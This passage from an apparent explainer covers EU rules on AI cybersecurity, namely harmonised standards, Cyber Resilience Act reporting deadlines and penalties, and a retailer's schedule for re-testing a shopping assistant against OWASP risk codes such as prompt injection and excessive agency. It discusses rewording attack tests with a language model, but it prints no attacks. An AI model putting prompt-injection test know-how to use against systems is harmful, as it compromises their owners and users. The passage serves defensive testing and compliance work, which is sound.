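Technical standards are meant to turn the law's general requirements into ones a company can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard, doesn't automatically give a company that presumption.

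A standard is easier to revise than a law, but years may still pass between versions. It could avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to check a current catalogue of attacks at set intervals and record what they did about each relevant one. It would then remain useful when the attacks changed, though companies would be less certain what an inspector expected.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

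The Cyber Resilience Act bases its reporting rules on events instead of attack types. Constantin explains that since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must also report severe security incidents. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

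| | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers of software and connected products |
| What they must do | Protect the system against attacks | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| Names types of attack | Yes | No |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | September 2026 |

The reporting rules don't need rewriting when someone invents a new attack, because they cover any vulnerability that criminals are exploiting, whatever the technique. But they depend on what counts as a vulnerability in a product. If a software company sells an assistant with a flaw that lets strangers read customers' orders, and criminals use it, the company has to report it. Excessive permissions in a sound product, as in the email assistant example, may not count.

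A 24-hour deadline also leaves no time to work out which edition a code came from. A manufacturer should be able to search its records by product version and component, and treat the OWASP code as an extra label.

### A procedure between editions

The retailer can decide in advance which events call for a review and how much to check, so it doesn't need to repeat every test each time someone publishes a new attack.

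| Event | Where to look | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE adds or changes a technique | The monthly list of ATLAS changes | Tests for product features the technique could affect |
| Open-weight models gain a new ability | AISI and CAISI results | Risk ratings that assumed few attackers had it |
| The assistant gets a new tool, permission or memory | The retailer's own release notes | Excessive Agency, Prompt Injection and the agentic list |
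| The model changes, including through fine-tuning or compression | Provider notices and file hashes | All tests that depend on the model's behaviour |
| An attack succeeds at the retailer or a similar company | Logs, suppliers and incident databases | The test that should have caught it |
| OWASP publishes a new edition | OWASP's announcements | Codes, scope, supplier questions and contracts |

One person should be responsible for checking the outside sources, perhaps for an hour or two a month. Changes to the assistant are more urgent and need a check before release, because the retailer controls their timing.

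The retailer should also reword its tests every few months. Maiorano's method needs only one request to a language model for each attack, and a person to check that the reworded attacks would still do harm. Keeping some tests private makes it less likely that a supplier has tuned its product to pass them. The old tests are still worth running because they show whether an update has brought back a vulnerability that the retailer had fixed.

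Each test record should include:

- the list, edition and full identifier
- the date and the version of the test set
- the exact model, with its hash if the retailer runs it
- the assistant's tools and permissions at the time
- the access the tester had, such as a chat window or the build system
- the result for each entry, as passed, failed, not tested or not applicable

Respan stresses the difference between "passed" and "not tested". A blank space in the report could look like good news to a buyer.

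A contract that requires tests against "the OWASP Top 10" lets the supplier choose whichever list and edition suit it. Requiring "the latest edition" removes that choice but could put a supplier in breach on the day OWASP publishes a new one. The retailer could name the 2026 edition and give suppliers six months to move to any later one, but require an earlier test if an attack is already causing losses.

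During those six months, reports can give both codes for each finding. A problem with the assistant's refund permissions would appear as LLM06:2025 and LLM03:2026, so a supplier still using the old list and an auditor using the new one could both find it.
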